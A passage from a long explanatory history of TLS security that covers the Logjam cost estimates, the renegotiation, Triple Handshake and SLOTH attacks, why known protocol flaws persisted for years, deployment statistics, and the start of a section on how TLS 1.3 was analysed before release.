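The defence is weaker for Logjam, which van der Merwe herself attributes to a protocol flaw. A browser and server could follow the standard fully and still be vulnerable. TLS 1.2 still left the cipher suite out of the signature, although its designers were already changing the signature format to make hash functions negotiable. Van der Merwe suggests that the IETF's working group may have been relaxed about such attacks because nobody had yet made one practical.

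Still, a better signature in TLS 1.2 would not have been enough to stop Logjam in 2015. Browsers also accepted TLS 1.0, and an attacker who can forge Finished messages can change the version number as well as the cipher suite, so the browser would then have expected the old kind of signature. Removing the export suites from TLS 1.1 had the same limitation.

A minimum length for the prime would have protected browsers from the attack in every version of the protocol, and either the IETF or the browser makers could have set one years earlier. The TLS 1.2 standard only recommended that browsers check the length against any local policy, and the major browsers accepted 512-bit primes.

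The US government also bears some responsibility, since the suites would not have existed without its rules. Adrian and colleagues write that the original key sizes were meant to be breakable only by the NSA. Twenty years later, anyone with about $100 could break a 512-bit RSA key. In 2015, when American and European politicians were discussing new ways for governments to read encrypted messages, Green took FREAK as proof that back doors are never worth it. The attacks support his point that a deliberate weakness can outlast the policy behind it. But the rules had eased fifteen years earlier, and they don't explain why so many servers still accepted the suites.

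### Longer primes and recorded traffic

An attacker needed to be a man in the middle to exploit 512-bit primes, because hardly any site used them unless somebody interfered with the connection. Among the million most popular domains, an eavesdropper who had prepared for every 512-bit prime could have read ordinary connections to only 118 HTTPS sites. Ordinary connections mostly used 1024-bit primes, and an attacker who could break those would only need to record the traffic.

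Forward secrecy protects old sessions from somebody who steals the server's private key, but not from somebody who can compute discrete logarithms. A recording of the session contains g^b mod p, from which such an attacker can recover b years after the server has deleted it. Replacing the prime later protects only new connections.

To estimate the cost of preparing for a 1024-bit prime, Adrian and colleagues started from a 768-bit computation that another team completed in 2016 with about 5,000 core-years of work. (A core-year is one processor core running for a year.) The running time of the number field sieve grows roughly in line with

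exp(1.923 × (ln p)^(1/3) × (ln ln p)^(2/3))

which increases by a factor of about 1,220 between 768 and 1024 bits. That gives around 6 million core-years. Once the preparation is finished, each connection would take about 30 core-days, which an attacker could spread over many processors.

Special-purpose chips would make this much cheaper. Adrian and colleagues estimate a total of $13 million for one prime, down from the hundreds of millions they estimated in 2015. Sieving in a year would cost $8 million and the linear algebra $5 million. These figures are very rough. The researchers warn that estimates from the formula alone are often wrong by a factor of ten, and they reached the $5 million by assuming that chips would bring the same savings here as other researchers expected for factoring. However, their earlier forecast for a 768-bit prime, 37,000 core-years, was more than seven times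 too high. The US programme that includes the NSA had a budget of $10.5 billion in 2012, so it could have afforded many times this cost.

An eavesdropper would have gained a lot because servers shared 1024-bit primes too. According to scans from early 2015, preparing to attack the most common prime on the web would have exposed ordinary connections to 17.9% of popular HTTPS sites. Preparing for ten primes would have raised this to 24%. Preparing for another prime, from a standard set published in 1998, would have exposed about 66% of the virtual private networks (VPNs) that used IPsec and 26% of SSH servers.

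Adrian and colleagues suspect that the NSA had already done this for VPNs. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe a system that decrypted VPN traffic without interfering with it. The system needed both sides of the key exchange and any password the two ends shared in advance, as an attack on Diffie-Hellman would. They admit that this is not conclusive, since the NSA might have obtained the keys in another way. The documents concern IPsec, so they are not evidence that anyone decrypted TLS traffic this way.

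### Raising the minimum

As with FREAK, either end could stop Logjam. Server operators could disable the export suites, and browsers could refuse short primes, as the major ones did. Chrome later dropped this form of Diffie-Hellman.

Adrian and colleagues recommended different minimum lengths for the two ends:

| Who | Recommended minimum | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Browsers and other clients | 1024 bits | A downgrade to export-grade primes |
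| Servers | 2048 bits | Precomputation by a government as well |

The figure for browsers was lower because 84% of the popular sites that supported Diffie-Hellman at the time used primes of 1024 bits or fewer. A browser that required 2048 bits would have been unable to use Diffie-Hellman with most of them. A browser that followed the recommendation was safe from Logjam but could still accept a prime that the researchers thought a government could break.

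For the longer term, they recommended elliptic-curve Diffie-Hellman, which replaces arithmetic modulo a prime with operations on the points of a curve. The number field sieve's precomputation does not apply to these curves. Kotzias (2018) found that by 2018 clients were offering export suites far less often, and that connections using them had also declined significantly.

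## Renegotiation, Triple Handshake and SLOTH

Logjam worked because the server's signature did not cover the cipher suite. Six years earlier, researchers had also found that nothing in a TLS handshake showed whether it opened a connection or continued an existing one. The IETF published a fix within months, but another team found a way around it in 2014.

### Joining two sessions

Either side of a TLS connection can ask to renegotiate, for example to refresh the keys or to let the user log in with a client certificate. If a site requires certificates only for certain pages, its server has to read the request before it can determine whether to renegotiate for a certificate. HTTP has no response code that tells a browser to resend its request over the newly authenticated connection, so the server applies the visitor's identity to the request it already has. *Renegotiating TLS* (Ray and Dispensa,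 2009) calls this an "authentication gap".

Marsh Ray and Steve Dispensa of the company PhoneFactor discovered the flaw in August 2009. According to van der Merwe, Martin Rex found it independently that November, during a discussion on the TLS working group's mailing list. An attacker on the network can exploit it as follows:

1. The victim's browser tries to connect to a shop. The attacker holds back its ClientHello.
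2. The attacker opens a separate TLS connection to the shop and sends the beginning of a web request.
3. The attacker forwards the browser's ClientHello through that encrypted connection. For the browser this is a first handshake, but for the server it is a renegotiation.
4. The attacker relays the rest of the handshake unchanged. The browser and server agree on new keys, and the browser sends its own request.

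Suppose the attacker sends these two lines in the second step, without a line break at the end:

```
GET /order?item=camera&ship-to=attacker HTTP/1.1
X-Ignore: 
```

The browser's request then follows directly, and the server reads the two pieces as one:

```
GET /order?item=camera&ship-to=attacker HTTP/1.1
X-Ignore: GET /account HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Cookie: SID=31d4d96e407aad42
```

The server ignores the unrecognised header "X-Ignore", including the victim's page request. It then uses the victim's cookie to authorise the attacker's order. The attacker cannot read the cookie or the reply, because both are encrypted with the new keys. The browser shows no warning, because it received the shop's genuine certificate.

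The Finished messages did not expose the attack because each covers only its own handshake, and the browser and server had identical records of that handshake. Ray and Dispensa tested this version against Apache. They also demonstrated client-certificate attacks against both Apache and Microsoft's web server.

Some experts thought the flaw mattered little. Wilson's *TLS Renegotiation Vulnerability* quotes IBM's security division, which pointed out that most major sites already used CSRF tokens, the random values that BREACH later targeted. These tokens would have stopped an order like the one above. But within a week of the disclosure, a graduate student, Anil Kurmus, had used the flaw to steal Twitter login details. Securosis' *What the Renegotiation Bug Means to You* warned that sites like Twitter were exposed because users could store and retrieve text with simple requests. An attacker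 could make such a site save the victim's request as a post and then read it. CSRF tokens were not designed to prevent this.

### Carrying the Finished values forward

*Transport Layer Security (TLS) Renegotiation Indication Extension* (Rescorla, Ray and colleagues, 2010), published as RFC 5746, repairs the flaw by tying each renegotiation to the handshake before it. The repair covers SSL 3.0 and every version of TLS then in use. Rescorla and colleagues had a draft ready by 26 November 2009, three weeks after Ray and Dispensa's paper.

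Both sides store the values from their last Finished messages and repeat them in the hello messages of the next handshake on that connection. A browser opening a new connection has no earlier values, so it sends an empty field. In the attack above, the server expects the Finished value from the attacker's handshake but receives the browser's empty field, so it ends the connection. The attacker cannot fill in the missing value, because the new Finished messages cover the hello messages and would reveal the change.

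This works as long as two different connections never have the same Finished values. That seemed a safe assumption, since the values depend on the master secret and on every message in the handshake.

### Three handshakes

*Triple Handshakes and Cookie Cutters* (Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2014) shows how to produce two connections with the same values. The attacker wants to impersonate a victim at a bank and runs a website that the victim visits. The victim uses the same client certificate at both sites.

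When the victim connects to the attacker's site, the attacker connects to the bank and passes the random value in each side's hello message to the other. With RSA key exchange, the victim encrypts a premaster secret with the attacker's public key. The attacker decrypts it, re-encrypts it with the bank's public key and sends it to the bank. Both connections then have the same premaster secret and random values, so they have the same master secret.

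Diffie-Hellman should prevent this, because both sides contribute to the secret. But the server chooses the prime, and no mainstream TLS library fully checked that it was one. If the bank's public value is P, the attacker sends the victim P as a public value too, along with the false prime P(P-1). Whatever exponent x the victim picks,

P^x mod P(P-1) = P

With P = 7, for example, the false prime is 42, and 7 × 7 = 49, which is 7 modulo 42. Further multiplications by 7 give the same result, so the victim's premaster secret is P. The attacker sends the bank's own base g back to it as the client's public value, and the bank raises g to its secret exponent, which also gives P.

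The Finished values still differ at this point, because one handshake contained the attacker's certificate and the other the bank's. The attacker waits for the victim to reconnect and resume the session, then resumes the session with the bank and relays the messages unchanged. A resumed handshake contains no certificates and relies only on the master secret, which both sessions share, so both connections have the same messages, keys and Finished values.

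The attacker, who still knows the keys, sends the bank a request that requires a certificate. The bank asks to renegotiate, and the attacker relays this handshake between the bank and the victim. The victim's hello message repeats the Finished value from the resumed handshake, which the bank expects, so the RFC 5746 check passes. The victim signs with the client certificate, and the bank attributes the attacker's earlier request to the victim.

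| Handshake | Keys on the two connections | Finished values | Attacker's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Same, known to the attacker | Different | Substitutes a certificate and matches the secrets |
| Resumption | Same, known to the attacker | Same | Relays everything |
| Renegotiation | New, unknown to the attacker | Same | Relays everything |

The attacker loses access to the connection after the third handshake, but can plant a script in the victim's browser beforehand. The script then runs inside the authenticated session with the bank.

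The attack on renegotiation put few people at risk because it affected only sites that asked for client certificates in this way. Bhargavan and colleagues found such sites among those of some banks, certificate authorities and VPN services. The Register (2014) reported that Langley told people not to panic, since most users had never used a client certificate. The victim's software also had to accept a change of server certificate during a connection, but the vast majority of the programs that Bhargavan and colleagues tested did so silently. Chrome, Internet Explorer and Safari soon stopped accepting such changes or fixed related behaviour.

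The first two handshakes were enough to defeat another defence, tls-unique. Some login protocols mixed a Finished value into the user's response to a password challenge so that a malicious server could not forward the response to the real one. After resumption, both connections had the same Finished value, so the real server accepted the forwarded response.

### Putting the certificate into the key

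Browsers could block the attack by refusing a new server certificate, but that did not protect the login protocols. Langley wrote that the underlying cause was that "the TLS handshake hashes in too little information, and always has". The master secret depended on the premaster secret and two random values, all of which the attacker could copy from one connection to another.

The IETF published a broader repair in September 2015 as RFC 7627. Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2015), in *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Session Hash and Extended Master Secret Extension*, whose authors also included Ray and Langley, changed the calculation to

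master secret = PRF(premaster secret, "extended master secret", session hash)

The session hash covers every handshake message up to and including the client's key exchange. Those messages include the server's certificate, so a connection to the attacker and a connection to the bank get different master secrets even if everything else matches. The attacker can no longer relay a resumed handshake, because Finished messages made with one secret fail under the other. An experimental OpenSSL version had no visible effect on speed, but as with RFC 5746, both ends had to support the extension.

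### What the proofs left out

By 2014 cryptographers had published several security proofs for the TLS handshake. Triple Handshake did not contradict any of them, because it depends on how resumption and renegotiation interact. Bhargavan and colleagues compared what the proofs covered:

| Work | Resumption | Renegotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Most proofs of the handshake | No | No |
| A 2012 analysis of TLS code | Yes | No |
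| A 2013 proof about renegotiation | No | Yes |
| The proof for the miTLS library, 2013 | Yes | Yes, if the application handles changes of identity correctly |

A proof that covered only renegotiation could correctly show that RFC 5746 worked, because without resumption the attacker could not make the Finished values match. The miTLS proof covered both renegotiation and resumption but left applications to handle the dangerous step, a change of certificate, which most of them ignored.

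Making the two keys match also did not violate the usual definition of a secure key exchange, under which nobody except the two parties may learn the key. In the first handshake, the victim knowingly connects to the attacker's server and the bank knowingly accepts a connection from the attacker's client, so the attacker is entitled to both keys. Bhargavan and colleagues agree that matching keys are not an attack in themselves, and become dangerous only when another part of the protocol treats them as proof of who is at the other end.

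Van der Merwe attributes the gap to analysis tools that were not broad or powerful enough. That is a fair excuse for the missing proof, but a weaker one for relying on what had not been proved, because the 2009 attack had already shown that one handshake could undermine another.

### SLOTH

The session hash, like the Finished messages and many signatures, represents a list of messages. It identifies them only if an attacker cannot find two lists with the same hash. Wang and Yu showed how to find such collisions in MD5 in 2005, yet TLS 1.2 allowed signatures based on MD5 alone in 2008.

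Many practitioners thought this was safe because each handshake contains fresh random values. They assumed that a forger would have to match the hash of a message somebody else had chosen, which takes about 2^128 attempts with MD5. Theoretical cryptographers, however, routinely assumed in their proofs that collisions were infeasible. Bhargavan and Leurent (2016) settled the disagreement in *Transcript Collision Attacks* by building working attacks. They named the attacks SLOTH, partly as a reference to "laziness in the protocol design community", according to The Register (2016).

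The SLOTH attack on client certificates again lets a malicious website impersonate a victim at a bank. It relies on a chosen-prefix collision, in which the attacker takes two different beginnings and computes an addition to each so that the results have the same hash. Because MD5 processes data block by block, the hashes stay equal if both texts then continue identically.

1. The victim connects to the attacker's site. The attacker prepares a request for a client certificate, which includes a list of trusted certificate authorities. The victim's software ignores names it does not know, so the list can hold meaningless data.
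2. The attacker computes the two additions, puts one in this list and the other in an unknown extension in a ClientHello to the bank, which ignores it.
3. The bank replies. The attacker copies the reply into the remaining space in the list and sends the list to the victim.
4. The two handshakes now have different messages but the same hash. The victim signs that hash, and the attacker forwards the signature to the bank.

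The attacker also sends the victim a false Diffie-Hellman prime, much like the one in Triple Handshake, to control the keys.

The computation depends on the victim's random value, so it has to happen while the victim waits. It took an hour on a 48-core workstation. A person would give up long before that, but Java programs would wait indefinitely. Bhargavan and Leurent demonstrated the attack between a standard Java client and server with default settings.

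They described attacks on other parts of TLS, and on IPsec's key exchange protocol (IKE) and SSH:

| Target | What has to collide | Hash computations | Practical in 2016? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client certificates, TLS 1.2 | MD5 | 2^39 | Yes, 48 core-hours |
| Server identity, TLS 1.3 drafts up to 7 | MD5 | 2^39 | Yes, 48 core-hours, on a prototype |
| tls-unique, TLS 1.0 to 1.2 | 12-byte Finished value | 2^48 | Yes, 80 GPU-days |
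| Server identity, TLS 1.2 | MD5 | 2^(128-x), after collecting 2^x signatures | No |
| Choice of cipher suite, TLS 1.0 and 1.1 | MD5 and SHA-1 together | 2^77 | No |
| Initiator's identity, IKEv1 | HMAC-MD5 | 2^65 | No |
| Initiator's identity, IKEv2 | SHA-1 | 2^77, in advance | No |
| Choice of algorithms, SSH-2 | SHA-1 | 2^77 | No |

The attack on tls-unique exploited the short length of TLS's Finished values. TLS 1.2 computed them with SHA-256 but kept only 12 bytes (96 bits), and finding a 96-bit collision takes about 2^48 attempts, however strong the hash function. Bhargavan and Leurent estimated the cost on rented computers at $140 for TLS 1.1 and $200 for TLS 1.2.

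Impersonating a TLS 1.2 server was much harder because the server's signature covers only a few values, which leaves no room for the additions. An attacker who had somehow collected 2^64 of the server's signatures would still need 2^64 computations per connection. Bhargavan and Leurent thought a well-funded adversary might manage this. About 31% of the million most popular websites supported MD5 signatures. Firefox also accepted them because of a bug, even though its developers had disabled them.

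### A revision that lowered the minimum

The change that allowed stronger hashes in TLS 1.2 also cut the number of computations needed to attack client certificates by a factor of about 275 billion. The attack would have taken 2^77 computations against the paired hashes of TLS 1.1, compared with 2^39 against signatures that used MD5 alone.

Van der Merwe writes that the designers should not have brought these signatures back. In their defence, earlier reviews had concluded that collisions did not threaten most uses of MD5 in internet protocols. But every implementation of TLS 1.1 already needed SHA-1, so it is hard to see what the designers gained by allowing MD5 on its own.

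To prevent attacks like Logjam, the designers of TLS 1.3 made the server sign the whole handshake, including the cipher suite. Unlike the data covered by the old signature, the handshake had room for an attacker to add data. Because the drafts still allowed MD5 signatures, the change would have let an attacker impersonate a server with as little computation as a client. The designers removed MD5 signatures in draft 8, partly because of Bhargavan and Leurent's findings.

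## Why known flaws stayed in deployed versions

SLOTH exploited a weakness in MD5 that Wang and Yu had published eleven years earlier. Gaps that long were normal for attacks on SSL and TLS. The gaps in the table are in calendar years.

| Attack | First public warning | First practical attack | Years between | Effective fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 1995, Rogaway on predictable IVs | 2011 | 16 | TLS 1.1 (2006), record splitting in browsers (2011–12) |
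| CRIME | 2001, Kelsey's mailing-list message on compression (paper in 2002) | 2012 | 11 | Switching off TLS compression (2012) |
| Lucky Thirteen | 2003, Möller on counting MAC blocks | 2013 | 10 | AEAD suites (2008), constant-time code (2013) |
| POODLE | 2003, Möller on unchecked padding | 2014 | 11 | Removing SSL 3.0 from browsers (2014–15) |
| RC4 attacks | 2001, Mantin and Shamir on biases | 2015 | 14 | AEAD suites (2008), IETF ban (2015) |
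| Logjam | 1996, Wagner and Schneier on the unsigned key-exchange type | 2015 | 19 | Minimum prime length in browsers (2015) |
| SLOTH | 2005, Wang and Yu on MD5 | 2016 | 11 | Disabling MD5 signatures (2015–16) |
| DROWN | 1998, Bleichenbacher on RSA format errors | 2016 | 18 | Disabling SSL 2.0 |
| Renegotiation | 2009, Ray, Dispensa and Rex | 2009 | 0 | RFC 5746 (2010) |
| Triple Handshake | None | 2014 | – | Extended master secret (2015) |
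| FREAK | None | 2015 | – | Library patches (2015) |

Some of these dates are debatable. Rogaway was writing about IPsec, and counting instead from Möller's 2002 email about TLS would shorten the gap for BEAST to nine years. Canvel and colleagues stole a password by timing padding checks in 2003, so the first practical padding attack arguably came ten years before Lucky Thirteen. Even so, eight of the eleven attacks followed a published warning, most of them by more than a decade.

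Three of the warnings were in one text file, Möller's summary on the OpenSSL website, last updated in May 2004. It described the flaws that BEAST and POODLE later exploited, and it advised servers to compute a MAC even after finding bad padding, to obtain "(nearly) uniform timing". Nine years later, AlFardan and Paterson measured the timing difference that remained.

Known flaws stayed in deployed versions for two reasons. Some were never fixed in the standard: TLS 1.2 still computed the MAC before padding and left the key-exchange type unsigned. Others were fixed in a newer version, but the older one remained in use. TLS 1.1 removed chained IVs and export suites in 2006, yet most connections still used TLS 1.0 when BEAST appeared.

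Paterson and van der Merwe call this process "design-release-break-patch". The TLS working group published a version, researchers attacked it, and the group responded by changing the next version or, increasingly after 2008, by publishing extensions and separate recommendations. Paterson and van der Merwe suggest several causes, which apply to different rows of the table.

### What the designers knew

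The flaws in the last three rows probably persisted because nobody had publicly described how renegotiation joined two sessions, how resumption could defeat the fix for that, or how a browser might accept an export key it had not asked for.

Lack of warning is a poor explanation for why the other flaws stayed, since Möller sent his messages of 2001, 2002 and 2003 to the working group's own mailing list. Mostly, people did not know how an attacker would use the flaws. Several mattered only if an attacker could make a victim encrypt the same secret thousands of times, next to text of the attacker's choice. BEAST showed in 2011 that a script in the browser could do this. CRIME, Lucky Thirteen and POODLE all used the same technique within about three years, which helps explain why warnings spread over a decade led to attacks so close together.

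Van der Merwe notes that BEAST and CRIME came from the "hacker" community, not from universities. The attacks required an understanding of both the cryptography and how websites use it, which few people had.

### Immature tools

Van der Merwe considers the old process understandable, given the lack of good analysis tools. Gajek and colleagues published an early analysis of TLS in 2008, the same year TLS 1.2 came out, but it covered only unauthenticated key exchange. In 2010, Morrissey and colleagues analysed a shortened handshake that did not encrypt its Finished messages.

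In the usual test for a key exchange, the attacker receives either the real key or a random string and has to tell which it is. TLS fails this test because it encrypts the Finished messages with the same keys as the application data, so an attacker can check whether the candidate key decrypts a recorded Finished message. Analyses that left out this encryption avoided the problem. The failure does no harm in practice, since a real attacker has no candidate key, but it meant that the standard definition did not apply. In 2012, Jager and colleagues published a definition that fitted TLS. The tools were immature partly because the protocol was hard to analyse.

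Better tools would probably have helped with Triple Handshake, which depends on how three handshakes interact, and with FREAK, which researchers found using software built on the miTLS library. But Wagner and Schneier found the flaw behind Logjam by reading the specification, and Möller's attacks were simple enough to describe in emails.

### A proof that held while the product failed

In 2011 Paterson, Ristenpart and Shrimpton proved that TLS's record layer met a strong definition of security. Two years later, AlFardan and Paterson showed how to recover plaintext from it, but their attack does not contradict the earlier proof.

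The proof shows that records are secure if the cipher and MAC are sound and an attacker cannot tell why a record failed to decrypt. In its mathematical model, decryption returns either the plaintext or a single error, and the time it takes is left out. On a real server, response times can reveal why a record failed. AlFardan and Paterson found that servers failed to meet the second condition even when they followed the TLS standards' advice.

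Earlier proofs also relied on conditions that deployed versions of TLS did not meet:

| Proof | Condition | What TLS did |
|---|---|---|
| Krawczyk, 2001 | A random IV for each message | TLS 1.0 reused the last ciphertext block |
| Morrissey and colleagues, 2010 | RSA encryption that resists tests with altered ciphertexts | TLS used the format that Bleichenbacher had attacked in 1998 |
| Paterson and colleagues, 2011 | An attacker cannot tell why decryption failed | Servers' response times gave the reason away |

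A reader could use such conditions as a checklist. Möller did this with Krawczyk's paper and found two gaps between the proof and the protocol within six months. It was dangerous to treat the conclusion as a statement about the software, as Krawczyk himself did when he wrote that the implementations then in use were safe.

### Compatibility

Many repairs would have stopped existing software from working. OpenSSL made its defence against attacks on chained IVs optional in 2002 because Internet Explorer and some other programs rejected it. TLS 1.1 and 1.2 kept the RSA format that Bleichenbacher had attacked, although a more resistant format, OAEP, was available. Researchers had found an attack on OAEP in 2001, but its standard included precautions by 2006. Van der Merwe presumes that the working group kept the older format for compatibility and because it trusted the existing countermeasure,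 despite OAEP's better security.

Klíma, Pokorný and Rosa had already given reason to doubt that countermeasure in 2003. A browser includes a version number in its RSA-encrypted secret to prevent version rollback, and some servers sent a distinct error if the number was wrong. A server checks the number only after finding that the message has the right format, so the error told an attacker that the format was right, which is the information Bleichenbacher's attack relies on. Meyer and Schwenk conclude in *Lessons Learned From Previous SSL/TLS Attacks* that a countermeasure against one vulnerability may create another.

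The old formats continued to cause security problems. *SSL Pulse*, Qualys SSL Labs' regular survey of popular sites, lists ROBOT, a later variant of Bleichenbacher's attack, and GOLDENDOODLE, which uses Vaudenay's 2002 padding technique against modern TLS software.

Refusing to support old software makes some connections fail. In *Not-quite-so-broken TLS*, Kaloper-Meršinjak, Mehnert and colleagues (2015) describe a library they wrote that enforced the protocol's rules strictly and did not support SSL 3.0 or export suites. About 10% of connections failed because of legacy clients. A research project can accept that failure rate, but a shop would lose customers. Tripwire's *My TLS Rant* blames many attacks on deliberate decisions to stay compatible with broken TLS software.

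However, compatibility does not explain every row. Browsers turned off TLS compression with hardly any disruption, and compatibility did not require the designers of TLS 1.2 to allow signatures based on MD5 alone or to leave the cipher suite unsigned.

### Working exploits and researchers' rewards

In Van der Merwe's view, the TLS community (the working group, software makers and site operators) repeatedly seemed to need a working attack before it dealt with a weakness.

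RC4 is an example of a flawed cipher that stayed in use. The 2013 attack on cookies encrypted with RC4 would have taken about 2,000 hours, even with a script that generated six million requests an hour. In February 2015, 74.5% of the sites in the SSL Pulse survey still accepted RC4. Another survey that January covered about 400,000 popular sites and found that 8.75% forced browsers to use RC4 even with TLS 1.1 and 1.2, which offered better ciphers. Van der Merwe, Garman and Paterson set out to make the attack more practical so that continued use of RC4 would become "indefensible".

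But people sometimes acted without an exploit. OpenSSL's developers changed their code in 2001 and 2002 after reading emails, and TLS 1.1 replaced the chained IV five years before BEAST. Publishing an attack did not always bring quick change either. *Coming of Age* (Kotzias, Razaghpanah and colleagues, 2018) covers 319 billion connections, mostly from universities and research networks in North America. RC4 use took several years to fall significantly after the attacks on it, and traffic showed no change after the attacks on CBC mode. The paper suggests that people either had no better option at the time or relied on patches. Heartbleed, by contrast, brought very rapid change. A server's owner could fix that bug with one update, without waiting for anyone else.

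Van der Merwe also points out that, under the old process, researchers gained most from a high-impact attack on a protocol already in use. This helps explain why most of the analysis came after release, but not why the designers disregarded some of the analysis they already had, such as Wagner and Schneier's warning about the unsigned key-exchange type.

### Loosely written specifications

Kaloper-Meršinjak and colleagues attribute many failures to the way the standards were written. The TLS standards are long prose documents that do not define an explicit state machine and omit some conditions that matter for security. Nobody can run them to check whether a program conforms. The team, based at Cambridge, wrote its own specification as an OCaml program, which could also check recorded connections made by other libraries. To resolve ambiguities in the official text, they had to read other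 people's code and test which interpretation worked.

This explanation fits FREAK well, because several teams of programmers had made the same mistake when they combined the message sequences. It fits the wider record less well. Kaloper-Meršinjak and colleagues examined 54 security advisories published from January 2014 to January 2015 for six TLS libraries and programs that used them. Fifteen concerned memory errors such as Heartbleed, which owe more to the programming language than to vague wording. State-machine errors were the second-largest group. Only four further advisories concerned flaws in the protocol itself, three for Triple Handshake and one for POODLE.

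Several of the best-known attacks exploited rules that were clear. TLS 1.0 specified exactly where each IV came from, and TLS 1.2 exactly which values the server signed.

Meyer and Schwenk also want precise specifications, with labels that identify each message's contents and error messages that reveal as little as possible. A label identifying the key exchange would have stopped Logjam in 2015, three years after their survey ends.

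The advice to implement a specification exactly as written is harder to accept, because departing from the specification sometimes made implementations safer. GnuTLS did not follow the standards' guidance on bad padding, and it leaked less information to the Lucky Thirteen attack than servers that did. Netscape's reference code included a check beyond those in the specification, which protected it from the key-exchange attack of 1996.

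### From publication to use

New versions took years to reach most connections. In 2012, 90% of the connections that Kotzias and colleagues observed used TLS 1.0, which was then thirteen years old. By 2018, 90% used TLS 1.2. TLS 1.1, which fixed the flaw behind BEAST, seems never to have carried most of the traffic.

In two surveys of popular sites, server support for TLS 1.2 rose from 11.4% in January 2013 to about 90% in February 2018. Support therefore passed 50% between four and ten years after the protocol was published.

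TLS 1.3, published in August 2018, spread faster. Helme (2026), in *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026*, counted the versions that popular sites chose when a modern client connected:

| Version chosen | June 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TLS 1.3 | 378,162 (68%) | 576,464 (89%) |
| TLS 1.2 | 180,121 (32%) | 70,395 (11%) |
| TLS 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| TLS 1.0 | 512 (0.1%) | 106 (0.02%) |

The percentages are shares of the sites in each column. TLS 1.3 thus had a majority in less than four years.

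Helme attributes much of the web's recent progress to a few large providers' default settings. In 2026, about 44% of the sites that responded used a key exchange designed to withstand quantum computers, because Cloudflare and Google had turned it on for their customers. Because a few companies run so many servers, far fewer people have to be persuaded to upgrade.

SSL Insights (2026) reports a lower figure for TLS 1.3 from SSL Pulse, 75.3% of its sites in June 2025. *Thou Shall Not Pass* (2026) cites the same percentage and attributes the shortfall mainly to support for operating systems that their makers no longer maintain.

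A site can choose a recent version for a modern client and still accept the older versions that POODLE and DROWN depended on. Sometime after January 2021, the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors internet security, reported that 7.2% of web servers still supported SSL 3.0 and 1.6% supported SSL 2.0. TechRadar's *Many of the world's top websites still support older, deprecated security protocols* describes an F5 survey in which the 100 most popular sites were more likely than less popular ones to keep old versions.

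The SANS Internet Storm Center thought the remaining support for TLS 1.0 and 1.1 was not a big problem, because most browsers would not use those versions. Administrators had reasoned the same way about SSL 2.0 before the DROWN attack. The comparison is a reason for caution, but it is not evidence that a similar attack on TLS 1.0 exists, because DROWN relied on features peculiar to SSL 2.0.

The IETF formally retired each old version long after publishing or adopting a better one:

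| Version | Released | Successor released | Retired | Years from successor to retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL 2.0 | 1995 | 1996 | 2011 | 15 |
| SSL 3.0 | 1996 | 1999 | 2015 | 16 |
| TLS 1.0 | 1999 | 2006 | 2021 | 15 |
| TLS 1.1 | 2006 | 2008 | 2021 | 13 |

Retiring protocol versions earlier might have put pressure on vendors, but the IETF could not disable those versions in deployed software. Five years after it retired SSL 2.0, the scans for DROWN found that many HTTPS servers still accepted the protocol. But browser makers began removing SSL 3.0 within weeks of POODLE, before the IETF retired it.

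### Warnings that came to nothing

The comparison of warnings and attacks is biased because it starts with famous attacks and works back to earlier predictions of them, which leaves out predictions that never came true. A fairer test would start with a list of weaknesses drawn up in advance.

Meyer and Schwenk's survey offers a small one. They described three attacks as still impractical:

- Wagner and Schneier's key-exchange confusion of 1996.
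- A 2012 variant by Mavrogiannopoulos and colleagues that used elliptic curves but needed too much computation.
- An attack from the 2011 paper on the record layer. It could distinguish an encrypted "YES" from an encrypted "NO", but only if the connection used MACs shortened to 80 bits.

Logjam, which closely resembles the 1996 attack, became practical in 2015. The other two attacks were not among the practical attacks of the following years. Five of the eight attacks that Bhargavan and Leurent listed in their SLOTH paper were impractical in 2016.

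Yee had warned by 1996 that the length of encrypted messages can reveal which page somebody is reading. Chen and colleagues demonstrated such leaks in real web applications in 2010, but no general repair followed. George Danezis suggested padding all web addresses and pages to equal lengths, but Meyer and Schwenk doubted that this was practical.

A designer in 2005 could not have known which of these warnings would matter. That is a fair defence for leaving a flaw in place where the repair was difficult, as with RC4 before its replacements were widely available. It is weaker where the working group was already writing a new version and the repair was small, such as signing the name of the cipher suite or computing the MAC after padding. Meyer and Schwenk advise taking every weakness seriously because "Unexploitability may not last forever". Following that advice everywhere would have taken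 a lot of work, but the working group could have made these two changes with little effort.

### SSH and IPsec

Two other encryption protocols from the same period differed from TLS in some design choices, so comparing them helps to show which flaws were specific to TLS and which were common at the time.

| | TLS | SSH | IPsec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of operations | MAC, then encryption | Encryption, with a MAC of the plaintext alongside | Encryption, then a MAC of the ciphertext |
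| Warning about predictable IVs | 2002 | 2002 | 1995 |
| Share exposed by breaking one common 1024-bit prime | 17.9% of popular HTTPS sites | 26% of servers | 66% of VPNs |

IPsec's order, encrypting before computing the MAC, would have protected TLS from Lucky Thirteen and POODLE. IPsec's designers chose it before Canetti and Krawczyk proved it secure, so a better choice was possible with the knowledge of the 1990s. But IPsec also had the problem of predictable IVs, and it relied on shared Diffie-Hellman primes more heavily than the web did.

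SSH chained its IVs as TLS 1.0 did, and was harder to attack only because its packets happened to begin with an encrypted length field. In the 2002 message that OpenSSL reproduced, Möller noted that TLS could have avoided the attack by putting the MAC at the start of each record.

All three protocols borrowed CBC mode, hash functions and published primes from the same sources, so the TLS working group's process cannot be the only cause of their shared flaws. TLS also had to protect browsers. Unlike an ordinary SSH session, a browser helps an attacker by running code from strangers and automatically attaching the user's login cookie to the requests that code makes.

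## How TLS 1.3 was analysed before release

The TLS working group developed TLS 1.3 differently from TLS 1.2. From April 2014, the group published a series of drafts and encouraged researchers to attack them before the final version appeared in August 2018. Paterson and van der Merwe call this process "design-break-fix-release".

The group wanted to remove the weaknesses of earlier versions and make connections faster. A new TLS 1.2 connection needs two round trips before the browser can send a request. Google's QUIC protocol had shown in 2013 that a returning browser could send data immediately. The group revised TLS instead of replacing it, because a new protocol would have needed new code libraries and might have brought new weaknesses.

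### What the designers removed

Many of the changes simply took out or replaced features that attackers had exploited:

| Feature of earlier versions | Attacks that used it | TLS 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | CRIME | None |
| RSA key exchange | Bleichenbacher's attack, FREAK, DROWN | Diffie-Hellman with fresh exponents |
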